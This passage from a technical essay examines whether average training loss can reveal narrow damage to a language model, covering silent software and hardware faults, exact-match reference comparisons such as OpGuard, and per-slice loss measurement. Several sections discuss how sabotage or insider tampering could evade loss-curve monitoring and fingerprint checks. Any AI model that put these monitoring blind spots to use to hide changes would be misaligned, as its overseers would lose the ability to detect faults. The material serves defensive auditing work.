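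Mircea and colleagues attribute the cancellation to opposing gradients. The weight changes that would improve the prediction of one token increasingly conflict with those that would improve the prediction of another. In the smaller models, where it was practical to calculate true per-token gradients, this opposition also rose to near its maximum as the loss began to fall more slowly.

This finding about individual tokens doesn't establish a narrow degradation, which would affect a whole slice of the data, such as a language or skill. One Icelandic sentence can get easier for the model while another gets harder, leaving Icelandic as a whole unchanged. Later steps probably also reverse some of the movement, since *D* was lower between checkpoints that were further apart. Larger models had less cancellation after the slowdown, and the largest in this analysis was still small. Average loss can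 fall smoothly despite a lot of movement in both directions, but finding out whether a particular language or skill got worse requires measuring it directly.

### Equal loss, different results after more training

Two models can give the same probabilities for all text of the kind they trained on and still differ in what they can learn next. Models with equal loss can therefore differ even when neither does better or worse on any slice of that text.

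*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) found that models with the same architecture and the same loss can perform differently. Others had already found this for models with different architectures. The models in the paper filled in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, and most were trained on artificial text generated by known rules, so that the lowest possible loss could be calculated exactly. In one set of models, the losses all lay between 3.204 and 3.208, but accuracy on a classification task that used the models' internal representations ranged from about 42% to 50%. Larger models did better at the same loss, and accuracy kept rising with further training after the loss had stopped falling.

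They also considered a hypothetical model that looks up the correct probabilities. It has the lowest possible loss, 3.196, yet its accuracy on the same task was only 39.7%, because those probabilities are a poor starting point for learning something else. Splitting the loss by language or subject would not reveal this weakness, because the loss is as low as it can be on every slice.

Two papers from 2026 found similar effects with ordinary next-token prediction. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed how the optimizer combines gradients. Standard training adds up gradients from several small batches, all computed at the same weights. Nexus instead makes a small update to a copy of the model after each batch, so that the next gradient is computed at slightly different weights. It then uses the copy's total change in weights as the update to the model. Under some assumptions about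 the loss, this favours changes that help several kinds of data at once.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained with a standard optimizer ended with a loss of 1.606, and one trained with Nexus ended with a loss of 1.602. The gap of 0.004 is smaller than the 0.0076 needed to distinguish two runs with different seeds.

| Test | Standard optimizer | Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 44.0 | 59.0 |
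| MATH, competition mathematics | 32.0 | 40.0 |
| HumanEval, programming | 43.0 | 47.0 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 47.8 | 48.9 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 32.8 | 29.6 |
| Average of eight tests | 37.1 | 40.3 |

The GPQA result may well be due to chance, because the model's loss on the correct answers to that test improved slightly. The gain on GSM8K is harder to dismiss, but it was only 2 points in models with 1 billion parameters. The average gain looks more reliable. When Chen and colleagues increased the size of the copy's steps, the average score rose from 38.2 to 39.5 and then to about 40, while the loss stayed between 1.598 and 1.602. At an even larger step size, the loss rose to 1.622 and the advantage mostly disappeared.

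The Nexus model also had a loss 0.012 nats lower on a separate private text collection, which was chosen because loss on it tends to correlate with benchmark scores. The difference between the models therefore showed up in this loss, though not in the pretraining loss that people normally watch.

The other 2026 paper, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues), found that models with higher pretraining loss can do better after fine-tuning, which is further training on particular tasks such as medical or mathematical reasoning. The researchers varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In one set of models, with 1 billion parameters and 140 training tokens per parameter, the pretraining loss was 2.6088 with the usual weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3, and 2.7064 with 1.0. After fine-tuning, both models with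 higher loss did noticeably better than the model with the lowest, so a team that chose its base model by loss would have picked the worst of the three.

Models with lower loss still tended to get better results across the experiments. Han and colleagues had at most ten models in each group. They caution that for very large models trained for a very long time, the benefit of lower loss may outweigh that of higher weight decay.

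### Evidence that equal loss means similar ability

A larger body of measurements suggests that average loss is a better guide than these cases make it look. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, collected over 6,000 checkpoints and compared each model's loss on one set of text with its loss on others. They included benchmark questions, for which they calculated the loss on the correct answer. The relationship followed a curve of the form

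*L*ᵧ ≈ *K* × (*L*ₓ − *E*ₓ)^κ + *E*ᵧ

where *L*ₓ and *L*ᵧ are the losses on the two sets, *E*ₓ and *E*ᵧ are the lowest losses reachable on them with the given training data, and *K* and κ are fitted constants. This is called loss-to-loss scaling. If two models lie on the same curve, equal loss on the first set implies equal loss on the second.

Models with the same training data nearly always shared a curve, and only a change of training data moved the curve substantially. Size, context length, learning rate and learning-rate schedule made almost no difference, and the tokenizer made only a small one. Llama and Mamba models followed nearly the same curves despite their different architectures. Llama uses attention, while Mamba carries forward a running summary of the text.

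This is strong evidence that models with equal loss don't usually have very different abilities. If they did, the checkpoints would be widely scattered, and for most sets of text they aren't. But the agreement looks close partly because the curves span several nats, from early checkpoints to finished models, which makes a difference of a few tenths of a nat look small. A difference of that size looks larger in a direct comparison of two models with about 420 million parameters, both trained on the educational web text FineWeb-Edu.

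| Text or test | Mamba, loss | Llama, loss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 3.01 | 3.02 |
| PIQA, everyday physics | 3.94 | 3.96 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 2.14 | 2.24 |
| ARC-Challenge, harder school science | 5.06 | 5.26 |
| ARC-Easy, easier school science | 5.27 | 5.73 |
| Average of the five tests | 3.88 | 4.04 |

The models perform almost identically on two of the tests. On ARC-Easy they differ by 0.46, about three times the gap in the average. A smaller pair of models trained on the same data had a gap of 0.36 in the same direction, so the difference is probably not due to chance in a single run. With other training data the gap was smaller, and Llama sometimes did better.

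### How both findings can be true

Part of the disagreement arises because the groups measured different abilities. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained with contexts of up to 3,076 tokens and tested short questions, whereas OlmPool's large differences were in tasks with 32,000 tokens. On short benchmarks, the OlmPool models were very close together, as loss-to-loss scaling predicts. The checkpoints in *LLMs on the Line* also had no fine-tuning and used weight decays of 0.033 and 0.1, while Han and colleagues found benefits after fine-tuning and from larger weight decays.

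In the Nexus experiment, one model scored 15 points higher on GSM8K than the other, solving a third more problems, but its loss on the GSM8K answers was only 0.032 nats lower. That difference would be hard to see on a loss curve that spans several nats.

Loss-to-loss scaling is most reliable for averages over several tests, as the ARC-Easy gap shows, and for large, common kinds of text. Nobody has yet shown that it holds as closely for a slice of text with a weight of 0.1% in the average loss.

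When looking for sabotage or a data fault, it is most important to distinguish targeted change from ordinary variation. The design and training changes in *LLMs on the Line* were all ones that developers make to improve a model. In 2023, Liu and colleagues instead tried to harm a model's abilities without changing its loss, by adding a second training objective meant to make it less useful for later tasks. Its loss was 3.206, against 3.204 for a normally trained model of the same size, but its accuracy on the classification task was 42.3%, against 49.2%. When they only left out two standard safeguards against overfitting, in a model trained on real books, the loss stayed at 1.85 and accuracy on two language tests fell by 1.3 and 1.4 points. The tasks were different, so the drops aren't strictly comparable, but trying to do damage at constant loss seems to reduce accuracy more than carelessness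 does.

Loss-to-loss scaling also assumes that both models learned from the same data. If an engineer changes the optimizer, keeps the data and gets the same loss, they can reasonably expect similar results on common short tasks. A faulty filter or a set of poisoned documents changes the data, which breaks the assumption. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile, a training corpus, shifted the curve slightly. A reviewer therefore has to confirm that two runs used the same data before relying on their equal loss.

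## Training faults that the loss curve barely showed

The models compared so far came from runs without software or hardware faults. Engineers have also documented runs with such faults, and in several of these the loss looked normal for days.

### A few corrupted rows at ByteDance

The embedding fault at ByteDance, mentioned earlier, is the best-documented example. As Zhou and colleagues tell it, the company was training a model for text and images on about a thousand GPUs. After just over 3,000 steps, an alert flagged the gradient norm, which is the overall size of the change that a batch calls for in the model's weights. Expert developers spent five days rerunning the job with different settings and kernels, and didn't find the cause. (The paper's list of bugs gives the symptom as a jump in the loss with a clean gradient norm, so it is unclear which signal raised the alarm.)

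The faulty run's loss exactly matched a correct run's through step 3,080. At step 3,081, the two differed by 0.00001, on a loss of about 4.5. That difference is less than 1/200 of the 0.0027-nat spread between seeds in small models, so comparing two runs with different seeds could not have revealed it. It was visible here because the runs were otherwise bit-for-bit identical.

The bug was in the kernel that updates the embedding table, the model's table of token representations. It could affect rare tokens alone because of how this table learns:

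1. The table has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. When the model reads a batch, it looks up the row of each token in the batch.
2. After the model has made its predictions, the training program works out, for each position, how the row used there should change.
3. A token may occur at several positions. The kernel then has to add up several changes for one row, and it does this with many threads working at the same time.
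4. In the faulty kernel, the result could depend on which thread finished first, which programmers call a race condition. For certain rare patterns of tokens, the sum came out wrong.
5. The wrong sums went into a few rows belonging to tokens in that batch. The kernel has nothing to add to the row of a token that isn't there.

The software also used this kernel only when a GPU had at most 3,072 token positions to process, so larger batches never triggered the bug. Later updates should soon correct an error in the row of a common token such as "the", which occurs in nearly every batch. An error in a rare token's row can last much longer, because the token may not occur again for thousands of steps.

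When the model next read one of the damaged rows, the error spread to the layers above and to other GPUs, and most GPUs held wrong values by the time the loss visibly diverged. Zhou and colleagues were trying to find the bug and did not report how well the model handled the affected tokens. The case is good evidence that a fault can start in a few rare tokens and barely move the loss, but it doesn't establish that the finished model would have been worse at those tokens in particular.

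### Two bugs in how GPUs share a model

Large models don't fit on one GPU, so engineers split many of the layers across several. The code that does this is complicated, and mistakes in it can affect every batch without producing an error message.

In *TTrace*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) examined one such bug in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework. Each GPU held part of the embedding table, and a mistake in the code made the model look up wrong rows. The loss stayed close to that of a correct run, taking about 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3%. The model could probably learn to use many of the wrong rows because the rows start out as random numbers.

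Jiang and colleagues note that developers have no guideline for how large a gap indicates a bug, and typically use a threshold of a few percent. At a loss of 2 nats, a 3% threshold is 0.06 nats. The half-nat increase in Icelandic loss in the earlier calculation raised the average by less than a hundredth of that threshold.

In the other case, the loss was accurate, but for a different model from the one users would get. Hugging Face trained BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 GPUs in 2022. Some small layers were not split, so several GPUs each held a full copy, and these copies were supposed to stay identical. *Training with Confidence*, by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, describes how a bug in the training library DeepSpeed made the copies slowly diverge. DeepSpeed limits the size of very large updates, but for these layers it applied the limit on the first GPU only.

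During training, each GPU kept using its own copy, and loss and accuracy looked normal. The problem would matter once someone merged the copies into a single file to use the model. The developers found it by luck after ten days, while investigating another error. They needed another 9 or 12 days to deal with it (the paper gives both figures).

In a small reproduction, merging the copies raised the validation loss by 0.014 nats after 2,000 steps of training with the bug, and by 0.033 nats after 4,000 steps. The damage to BLOOM was therefore probably broad rather than narrow, and measuring the merged model's loss would have been a simple way to look for it.

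TrainCheck, the tool this paper introduces, checks rules instead of the loss. It infers rules that always hold in training programs that work correctly, such as "these copies have equal weights", and then checks them continuously in a new run. It detected 18 of 20 silent errors that the researchers reproduced from real projects, each within a single training step. This method needs no second run, but it can find only faults that break a rule it has learned. For example, a filter that deletes all Icelandic pages would not break the rule about equal weights.

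The researchers also collected 88 silent errors with known causes. User code and training frameworks accounted for 32% each, and hardware and drivers for 12%. Most cases came from public bug reports, so the proportions may differ inside large companies.

### Hardware that computes wrongly

Researchers have studied silent data corruption more systematically than software bugs. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored ByteDance training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have one incident about every eight days. Most of the incidents set off none of the training framework's alarms, such as those for infinite or undefined values. At least one caused sharp spikes in both loss and gradient norm.

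These faults are also hard to reproduce. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU that had already produced an error, and the loss differed in only one run.

Zheng and colleagues found that ordinary monitoring of loss and gradient norm together caught 25% of the confirmed defective GPUs. When they deliberately altered values during training, monitoring the loss caught 16% of the faults, on average 127 steps after the faults began. In another test, they changed a tenth of the values by 1% or 10%. The loss initially differed from that of an unaltered run by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on.

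A missed fault does not necessarily harm the model. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, using 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's checks. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. The software they used made healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

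In pretraining, the loss on every faulty machine was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's weights. They drifted at about the same rate on most of the faulty machines, even though some made errors far more often than others. This suggests that the errors pushed training onto a slightly different path, much as a new random seed does, and that ordinary training then widened the gap.

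The researchers then fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter model on six question-answering tasks. Most of the models from faulty machines differed from the model from a healthy machine no more than a second healthy run with a new random seed did. On CosmosQA, a reading test, the new seed changed 6.7% of the answers, while one typical faulty machine changed 6.2% and kept accuracy within a percentage point of the healthy model's. The exception was a machine on which the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning. Its model got every CosmosQA question wrong but did about as well as the others on the two other tasks reported in the paper's main text.

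This is fairly strong evidence that not every hardware error does serious damage, especially since each model trained entirely on a faulty machine, whereas one bad machine in a large run contributes only a small part of each update. It is weaker evidence about narrow damage, because we can't tell from the number of changed answers whether they are scattered at random or concentrated in one subject.

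Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, got a similar result by injecting errors. They flipped chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training a 60-million-parameter model for 1,000 steps. Without errors, the model's loss was 4.30, with a spread of 0.006 across ten seeds. Flips that changed a number only slightly had no noticeable effect on the loss. Flipping some of the bits that set a number's order of magnitude raised the loss beyond that spread or produced undefined values, which are hard to miss. In a second experiment, injected errors changed the weights in every run, even when the loss stayed normal.

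Small random hardware errors tend to act like noise and large ones often disrupt the whole run, so neither seems likely to cause serious damage in only one subject. The embedding bug is more worrying in this respect because it acted on particular tokens.

The faults in real runs were all accidents, and the injected errors were not designed to damage a particular ability. These cases show that a small fault can go unnoticed in the loss curve, but not how often sabotage would succeed. A saboteur could test changes beforehand and discard those that the monitors detect, but sabotage has to produce a particular effect that survives the rest of training, which most random errors don't do. The record is also incomplete, because it contains only faults that somebody eventually noticed. Estimating the success rate of sabotage would require planting faults on purpose.

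### Comparing a run with a reference

Engineers can check whether a run performed the calculations it was supposed to, instead of whether its loss curve looks normal. For this they need a reference run, which might use an earlier version of the software, different settings or other machines. Zhou and colleagues distinguish three degrees of agreement between the two runs.

Behavioural agreement means the two runs have similar loss curves or test scores. This is the weakest standard, and the runs with the faults above all met it for some time.

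Numerical agreement means that the intermediate tensors, the large arrays of numbers that pass from one operation to the next, have close values. They rarely match exactly because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 258.

The difficulty is deciding how close is close enough. TTrace handles this by running a trusted single-GPU version of the program twice, the second time with inputs changed by about one rounding error. If *A* is a tensor from the first run and *B* the same tensor from the second, the relative difference is

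‖*A* − *B*‖ ÷ ‖*A*‖

where ‖*A*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in *A*. This shows how much rounding alone can change each tensor. If the multi-GPU program differs by clearly more, it probably has a bug. One training step is enough for the comparison, and the method found 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM. But it can miss an error that is smaller than the effect of rounding. When Zhou and colleagues adapted TTrace to 20 faults from ByteDance, it flagged 11 and missed those with extremely small corruptions.

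The strictest standard is bit-for-bit agreement, in which every number in every compared tensor is the same. It needs no threshold, but engineers first have to remove all harmless differences by fixing the random seeds, the order of the data, the choice of kernels and the order in which GPUs add their results. Zheng and colleagues found that doing this changed the time per training step by less than 0.01%.

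OpGuard, the tool that Zhou and colleagues built, then finds the first operation that differs:

1. It runs both programs for a few steps to find operations that they have in common, such as an attention block or a normalization.
2. In the main runs, it computes a short fingerprint of the tensors that enter and leave each of these operations. The fingerprint combines all the numbers into 32 bits, in such a way that changing any single bit of the tensor changes the fingerprint.
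3. It matches up the two lists of fingerprints, allowing for operations that ran in a slightly different order.
4. It goes through the matched pairs until it reaches the first mismatch. The fault is usually in that operation or in the one that supplied its input.

An early version of OpGuard did not yet cover the kernel that caused the embedding bug. It flagged the next operation that read the corrupted table, and the engineers needed one more test to find the kernel. This took about 15 minutes, after five days of searching by hand. In another case, a hardware error changed a single bit and sent a token to the wrong part of the model, which caused a crash about 30 operations later. Engineers had spent 14 days on that fault, and with OpGuard they needed half an hour.

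Exactness helped OpGuard locate these faults. It located all 20, but only 7 when Zhou and colleagues removed the controls on harmless variation and accepted differences of up to 0.001.

### What the comparison costs

The overhead depends mostly on how many operations the tool checks. Some methods also avoid a second run. Lei and colleagues check a matrix product *AB* by comparing its row sums with *A* times the row sums of *B*. The two must be equal, and comparing them takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication. If they differ by too much, the GPU repeats the multiplication when it is idle. Park, Kim and colleagues, in *SpareTrain*, execute every operation twice, partly in idle time, and have tested this on up to 32 GPUs.

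| Check | Extra running time | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap checks, with suspicious results recomputed (Lei and colleagues) | 0.9% | No |
| Every operation executed twice (Park and colleagues) | 3–14% | No |
| Fingerprints of data passed between groups of GPUs (Zheng and colleagues) | under 4% | Yes, for fewer than 100 steps |
| OpGuard, skipping matrix multiplications and other trusted operations (Zhou and colleagues) | 25–44% | Yes |
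| OpGuard, all operations | 78–94% | Yes |
| Saving every tensor in full | about 3,000 times as long | Yes |

Checking a whole run with OpGuard at full coverage would take almost four times the computing time of the run alone, because the check involves two runs that each take nearly twice as long. This is hardly practical for a run of several months, so engineers usually replay a short stretch from a saved checkpoint. This is efficient when a symptom indicates where to look, but otherwise they have to choose stretches at random. If a fault affects 50 separate steps and the replays cover 1% of the run, they have about a 40% chance of including at least one of those steps.

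### Faults that an exact match can miss

Comparing a training run with a reference run can miss a bug that both runs share. The faulty embedding kernel had been in PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, for seven years, so almost any reference run would have included it. Comparison exposed the bug because the kernel's result varied with the timing of the threads. If the kernel had made the same mistake every time, two runs that used it would have matched exactly.

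To detect hardware faults, Zheng and colleagues have two groups of GPUs process the same batch, and bring in a third if the results differ. This check would miss an error that all the groups made, but they consider that unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and fail independently. That is reasonable for accidental faults. However, an insider who can change the shared training code can put the same fault into every group. A comparison meant to detect tampering therefore needs a reference that the suspected insider could not alter.

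The replay also has to trigger the fault. One ByteDance job failed on 1,024 machines but ran normally when engineers repeated it on 512, because they had left out the defective machine. A replay without the rare token patterns would likewise miss the embedding bug. The measuring code can also interfere. When Zheng and colleagues added detailed monitoring to two defective GPUs, both made fewer errors, probably because the extra work changed the timing.

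OpGuard's fingerprint ignores the order of the numbers, so swapping two rows of the embedding table leaves the table's fingerprint unchanged, even though the model would then confuse two words. Later operations would reveal the swap, but only on text that contains at least one of the words. This weakness matters more for sabotage than for accidents, and Zhou and colleagues accept it because the faults they look for rarely leave the fingerprint unchanged. Someone checking for deliberate changes could use a cryptographic hash instead, which takes more computation.

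Bit-for-bit comparison also assumes that both runs should read the same data. If a change in data preparation affects only one of them, the first operation differs, and OpGuard can't trace the cause further back. This happened with one of the ten public bugs that Zhou and colleagues examined. If both runs read the same bad data, such as web pages from which a filter has removed all the Icelandic, they can agree on every bit. Finding that fault requires inspecting the data or testing the model on Icelandic.

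## Measuring loss separately by domain, language and token

The most direct way to test a model on Icelandic is to measure its loss on Icelandic text alone, so that other data doesn't dilute the result. A rise of 0.5 nats in Icelandic loss then shows up as 0.5 nats, however little Icelandic the training data contained. The measurement also takes little compute, because it needs only one forward pass over the text and no training. Choosing the text and working out what a change means are harder.

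### Choosing and preparing the text

Many documents come with labels that can define slices, such as a web address, a forum name or a file extension. Paloma, Magnusson and colleagues' benchmark of 546 domains, relies on such labels. Its domains include 167 academic fields, 99 large websites, 49 sections of Wikipedia, 100 Reddit forums and 100 programming languages. Two more contain tweets, one in African-American English and the other in White-aligned English, so a tester can check whether a model handles one dialect worse than the other.

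A classifier can label documents that lack useful labels. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes classifiers that sorted web text by 24 topics and 20 levels of quality into 480 groups. The developers used these groups to decide what to train on, but the groups could also serve as slices for measuring loss.

In a multilingual run, the writing system is an even simpler label, because the Unicode standard assigns every character to a script. A short program can add up the loss separately for Arabic, Cyrillic or Thai tokens. It can't separate languages that share a script, though, so it would group Icelandic with English under Latin.

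Labels on whole documents are also rather coarse. When Rathi and Radford classified educational web pages, their document classifier marked 18% of the pages as medical, but about 77% of pages contained at least one medical token. In the pages marked as medical, only half of the tokens were medical. A slice of "medical documents" would therefore miss a lot of medical text and include a lot of non-medical text.

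When Magnusson and colleagues search the training data for copies of their test text, they ignore paragraphs of fewer than 13 words, which may match by coincidence. They don't check code, because it consists largely of short lines that occur in many programs. A reviewer can't change the training data of a finished run, but they can delete the overlapping test documents or use text published after that data was collected. They should also avoid cleaning the test text with the scripts used on the training data, because those scripts could damage both in the same way.

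Most benchmarks of this kind follow the scoring method of *The Pile* (2021), a paper on a large training corpus. They score each document separately, split long documents into segments that fit the model's context, and count every token once. Tokens near the start of a segment have little text before them, so their loss is higher. Magnusson and colleagues found higher perplexity on short posts from the social network Gab than on long 4chan threads, and they attribute the difference mostly to length.

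It therefore makes little sense to compare losses on different slices. Bits per byte doesn't solve this problem across languages, because a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and an unaccented Latin letter only one. Comparing two models on the same slice avoids both problems.

### Recording the loss by source during training

A team can also split up the training loss. The program that assembles the batches tags each sequence with its source, and the training program then averages the loss over the tokens with each tag. This takes almost no extra computation.

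Loss measured separately on a small source is noisy. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.04% of the training mix in *Olmo 3*. A batch for the 7-billion-parameter model had about four million tokens, so an average of about 1,700 came from these sources, less than a quarter of one full sequence. If their text varies as much as the web text that Ajroldi and colleagues measured, reducing the standard error to 0.01 nats takes about 800 sequences of 4,000 tokens, or about 2,000 training steps.

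The token counts can be as useful as the losses. If a faulty filter deletes all the Icelandic pages, training loss on Icelandic can no longer be measured, but the token count for the Icelandic tag falls to zero.

Comparing training loss with held-out loss can also show whether the data or the model has changed. When Marin, an open project that publishes accounts of its training runs, trained a 32-billion-parameter model, the training loss moved to a different level near step 190,000 and stayed there, while the held-out losses remained stable. The team concluded that the data had shifted, although nobody had changed the mix. Their shuffling program stepped through documents at a fixed interval, which had probably put related documents into the same batches. The shift did not recur after they restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a better shuffle and cleaner mathematical data.

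Marin's program kept the share of each source constant, so token counts by source would have looked normal. Measuring loss separately for each source might have shown which one had shifted.

### Comparing two models on the same documents

A fixed set of held-out documents avoids the variation between training batches. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis* describes a tool that scores two models on the same documents and reports the gap in loss for each slice in bits per byte. A positive gap means the first model is worse. The tool spreads each token's loss over the bytes the token covers, so the models can have different tokenizers. It also lists the documents with the worst results.

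By default, the tool uses at most 256 documents per slice and the first 32 KiB of each. Pairing makes this sample large enough for many purposes. Suppose the loss varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, because some documents are much harder to predict than others. If each model were evaluated on a different set of 256 documents, the difference between their average losses would have a standard error of √2 × 0.5 ÷ √256, or 0.044 nats.

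If both models read the same documents, we can subtract one model's loss from the other's on each document, and most of the variation in difficulty cancels. Suppose that these paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The standard error of their average is then

0.05 ÷ √256 = 0.003 nats

A shift of 0.01 nats is about three times this standard error, so it is visible. The same shift in a slice that makes up 0.1% of the data would change the average loss by 0.00001 nats, less than 1/250 of the noise floor.

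The standard error covers only the choice of documents. It can establish that two models differ on this kind of text, but two healthy runs with different seeds also differ. If we assume that the seed affects the slice as much as it affected the average loss in the earlier calculation, with a standard deviation of 0.00267 nats per run, the standard deviation of the difference is

√(0.0031² + 2 × 0.00267²) = 0.0049 nats

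With the usual threshold of two standard deviations, a shift has to exceed 0.0098 nats, so 0.01 only just passes.

| Documents in the slice | Error from the choice of documents | Smallest visible shift between runs with different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 256 | 0.0031 | 0.0098 |
| 1,024 | 0.0016 | 0.0082 |
| 4,096 | 0.0008 | 0.0077 |

Adding more than a few hundred documents hardly helps, because the effect of the seed remains. That effect may well be larger on a narrow slice than on the average loss, where variations in different slices can cancel. Only scoring several healthy runs on the slice would show whether it is. But even if the seed effect were ten times as large, a shift of 0.076 nats in the slice's loss would be visible. The slice's loss would have to shift by 7.6 nats, a hundred times as much, for the damage to be detectable in the average loss.

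These calculations also assume that the documents are independent. If the 256 documents come from only three websites, they contain much less information than the formula implies. Comparing hundreds of slices will also turn up some shifts that are due to chance.

The reference can be another run or an earlier checkpoint of the same run, but the two models must be at comparable stages. Loss drops when the learning rate falls near the end of training, so Magnusson and colleagues recommend comparing checkpoints that have completed the same fraction of their runs. Loss also depends on which copy of the weights is scored. While training its 8-billion-parameter model, Marin kept a running average of the weights alongside the current ones. On C4, a collection of cleaned English web text, the averaged weights had a loss about 0.015 bits per byte lower. At four bytes per token, this is about 0.04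 nats, four times the shift in the example.

### Subjects removed by a filter

The medical filtering experiment is a good test of the method because Rathi and Radford knew what they had removed. They measured loss on medical articles from PubMed, biology papers from bioRxiv, and papers from other fields. They also removed the non-medical tokens from the medical set and the medical tokens from the other two sets.

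For the largest model, hiding the medical tokens during training left the medical loss where an ordinary model trained with 7,000 times less compute would have been. Leaving out whole medical documents gave a factor of only about 30. The conversion from loss to compute, which resembles a method in Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, works as follows:

1. Train ordinary models of several sizes on unfiltered data, and plot their medical loss against their training compute on logarithmic axes.
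2. Measure the medical loss of the filtered model.
3. Find the point on the ordinary models' curve that has the same loss, by drawing straight lines between the measured points.
4. Divide the compute used for the filtered model by the compute at that point.

Suppose that ordinary models have a loss on medical text of 3.0 nats after 10¹⁸ training operations and 2.5 after 10²⁰, and that a filtered model trained with 10²⁰ operations has a loss of 2.8. An ordinary model would reach 2.8 after about 5.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, so filtering has reduced the model's effective training compute on medical text by a factor of about 17.

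The factor of 7,000 in compute corresponds to a factor of about 84 in model size. Rathi and Radford increased the training data along with the size of the model, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. Their 1.8-billion-parameter model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 22 million parameters. The nearest models they list have 13 million and 61 million parameters, and with so few points on this part of the curve, the exact factor is uncertain.

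Expressing a change in loss as a factor of compute can make it look larger than it is, because loss falls slowly with compute. Under the formula that Ajroldi and colleagues fitted to web text, cutting compute by a factor of 7,000 at this scale raises the loss by about 1.25 nats, which is still a very large change for one subject.

Performance in other subjects declined little, as in *Deep Ignorance*. Only scores in biology, which is close to medicine, were slightly lower.

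If the pages marked as medical in this experiment were of average length, their medical tokens alone made up about 9% of the data. A rise of 1.25 nats on those tokens would raise the average loss on unfiltered text by 0.11 nats, which is easy to notice. But the training loss excluded the medical tokens, as would the loss on a held-out set filtered the same way. The separate medical set was necessary mainly because it contained the text that the filter removed.

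The damage also depended on when the filtering began. In a separate test on models of up to 521 million parameters, a filter that started 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective. A data fault that begins late in a run will probably be harder to find.

Paloma shows that ordinary data cleaning can leave similar gaps by accident. Magnusson and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models, each on a different corpus. Three of these corpora contained only text from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The model trained on one of the three, C4, had a perplexity of 391,171 on a set of scientific papers from arXiv, or a loss of 12.9 nats per token. Guessing uniformly at random over its vocabulary of roughly 50,000 entries would have given a loss of 10.8. The other two Common Crawl models had perplexities of 21,652 and 1,409 on Max, a programming language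 for music.

The models trained on more varied corpora had no gaps of this kind. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that a single set of cleaning rules removed certain types of text completely from the Common Crawl corpora.

### Changes caused by formatting

The same C4 model had a perplexity of only 14 on another collection of academic papers, which overlaps with the first. The main difference was probably the format, since the first collection contains a lot of LaTeX, the code scientists use to typeset formulas. The model's weakness was with LaTeX, but someone who knew only that the first collection contained scientific papers might have concluded that the model lacked scientific knowledge.

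Formatting can also raise the loss on a slice while the average loss falls. Marin regularly lowered the learning rate of its 8-billion-parameter model for a short phase, called a cooldown, to check the model's progress. At step 200,000, the team lengthened these cooldowns from 1,000 to 2,000 steps. The training loss fell, as did the loss on C4, Wikipedia and academic papers, but the loss rose markedly on Reddit posts, 4chan threads, tweets and a few other Paloma slices.

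The cause was a space character at the end of every text in some Paloma domains. Marin's training documents did not have this space, and after the longer cooldown the model had become more certain that a document would not end with one. For example, if the probability of the final space fell from one in a thousand to one in a million, the loss on that token would rise by 6.9 nats. This would add 0.14 nats per token to a post of 50 tokens, but only 0.0014 to an article of 5,000. A reviewer who looked only at the slice losses could easily have thought that the model was getting worse at informal English.

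Later in the run, loss on C4 rose a lot during the first long cooldown, when Marin added new data, and fell a lot during the second, which used a different mix. The first cooldown nevertheless produced a model that did well on standard benchmarks. Marin attributes both changes in loss to differences in how the web text had been prepared, but did not investigate, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

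Some test questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accidentally got into the training data for Marin's 32-billion-parameter model. The model scored about 22 points below the weakest model Marin compared it with, even though the leak should have raised its score. The usual version of the test has small calculator notes in the worked solutions, but the leaked copies didn't. The model had learned the solutions without the notes, so it gave the notes very low probability. Its results looked much more reasonable on a version without them. Loss measured on the usual solutions would have suggested that the model had lost its ability to do arithmetic, when the cause was the difference in format.

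A fall in slice loss can also be misleading. In a series of short experiments, Marin gave a partly trained model extra text from reputable sources such as arXiv and Wikipedia. The loss on similar held-out text fell, but benchmark scores did not improve, and general task performance got worse. The team attributes this to the sources containing less material such as multiple-choice questions than the wider web.

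A reviewer can easily check for many formatting effects by scoring the same documents again with trailing spaces removed, line breaks standardized or markup stripped, and seeing whether the loss gap between two models disappears. If the gap is the same in every version, formatting is a less likely explanation.

### Looking inside a slice

A slice loss is still an average, so it can hide damage in the same way as the overall loss. Suppose that drug doses make up 0.1% of the tokens in a medical slice, and a fault raises the loss on them by 5 nats. The slice loss rises by only 0.005 nats, which is about half the threshold for 256 documents, so a model could get most doses wrong and still appear fine at medicine.

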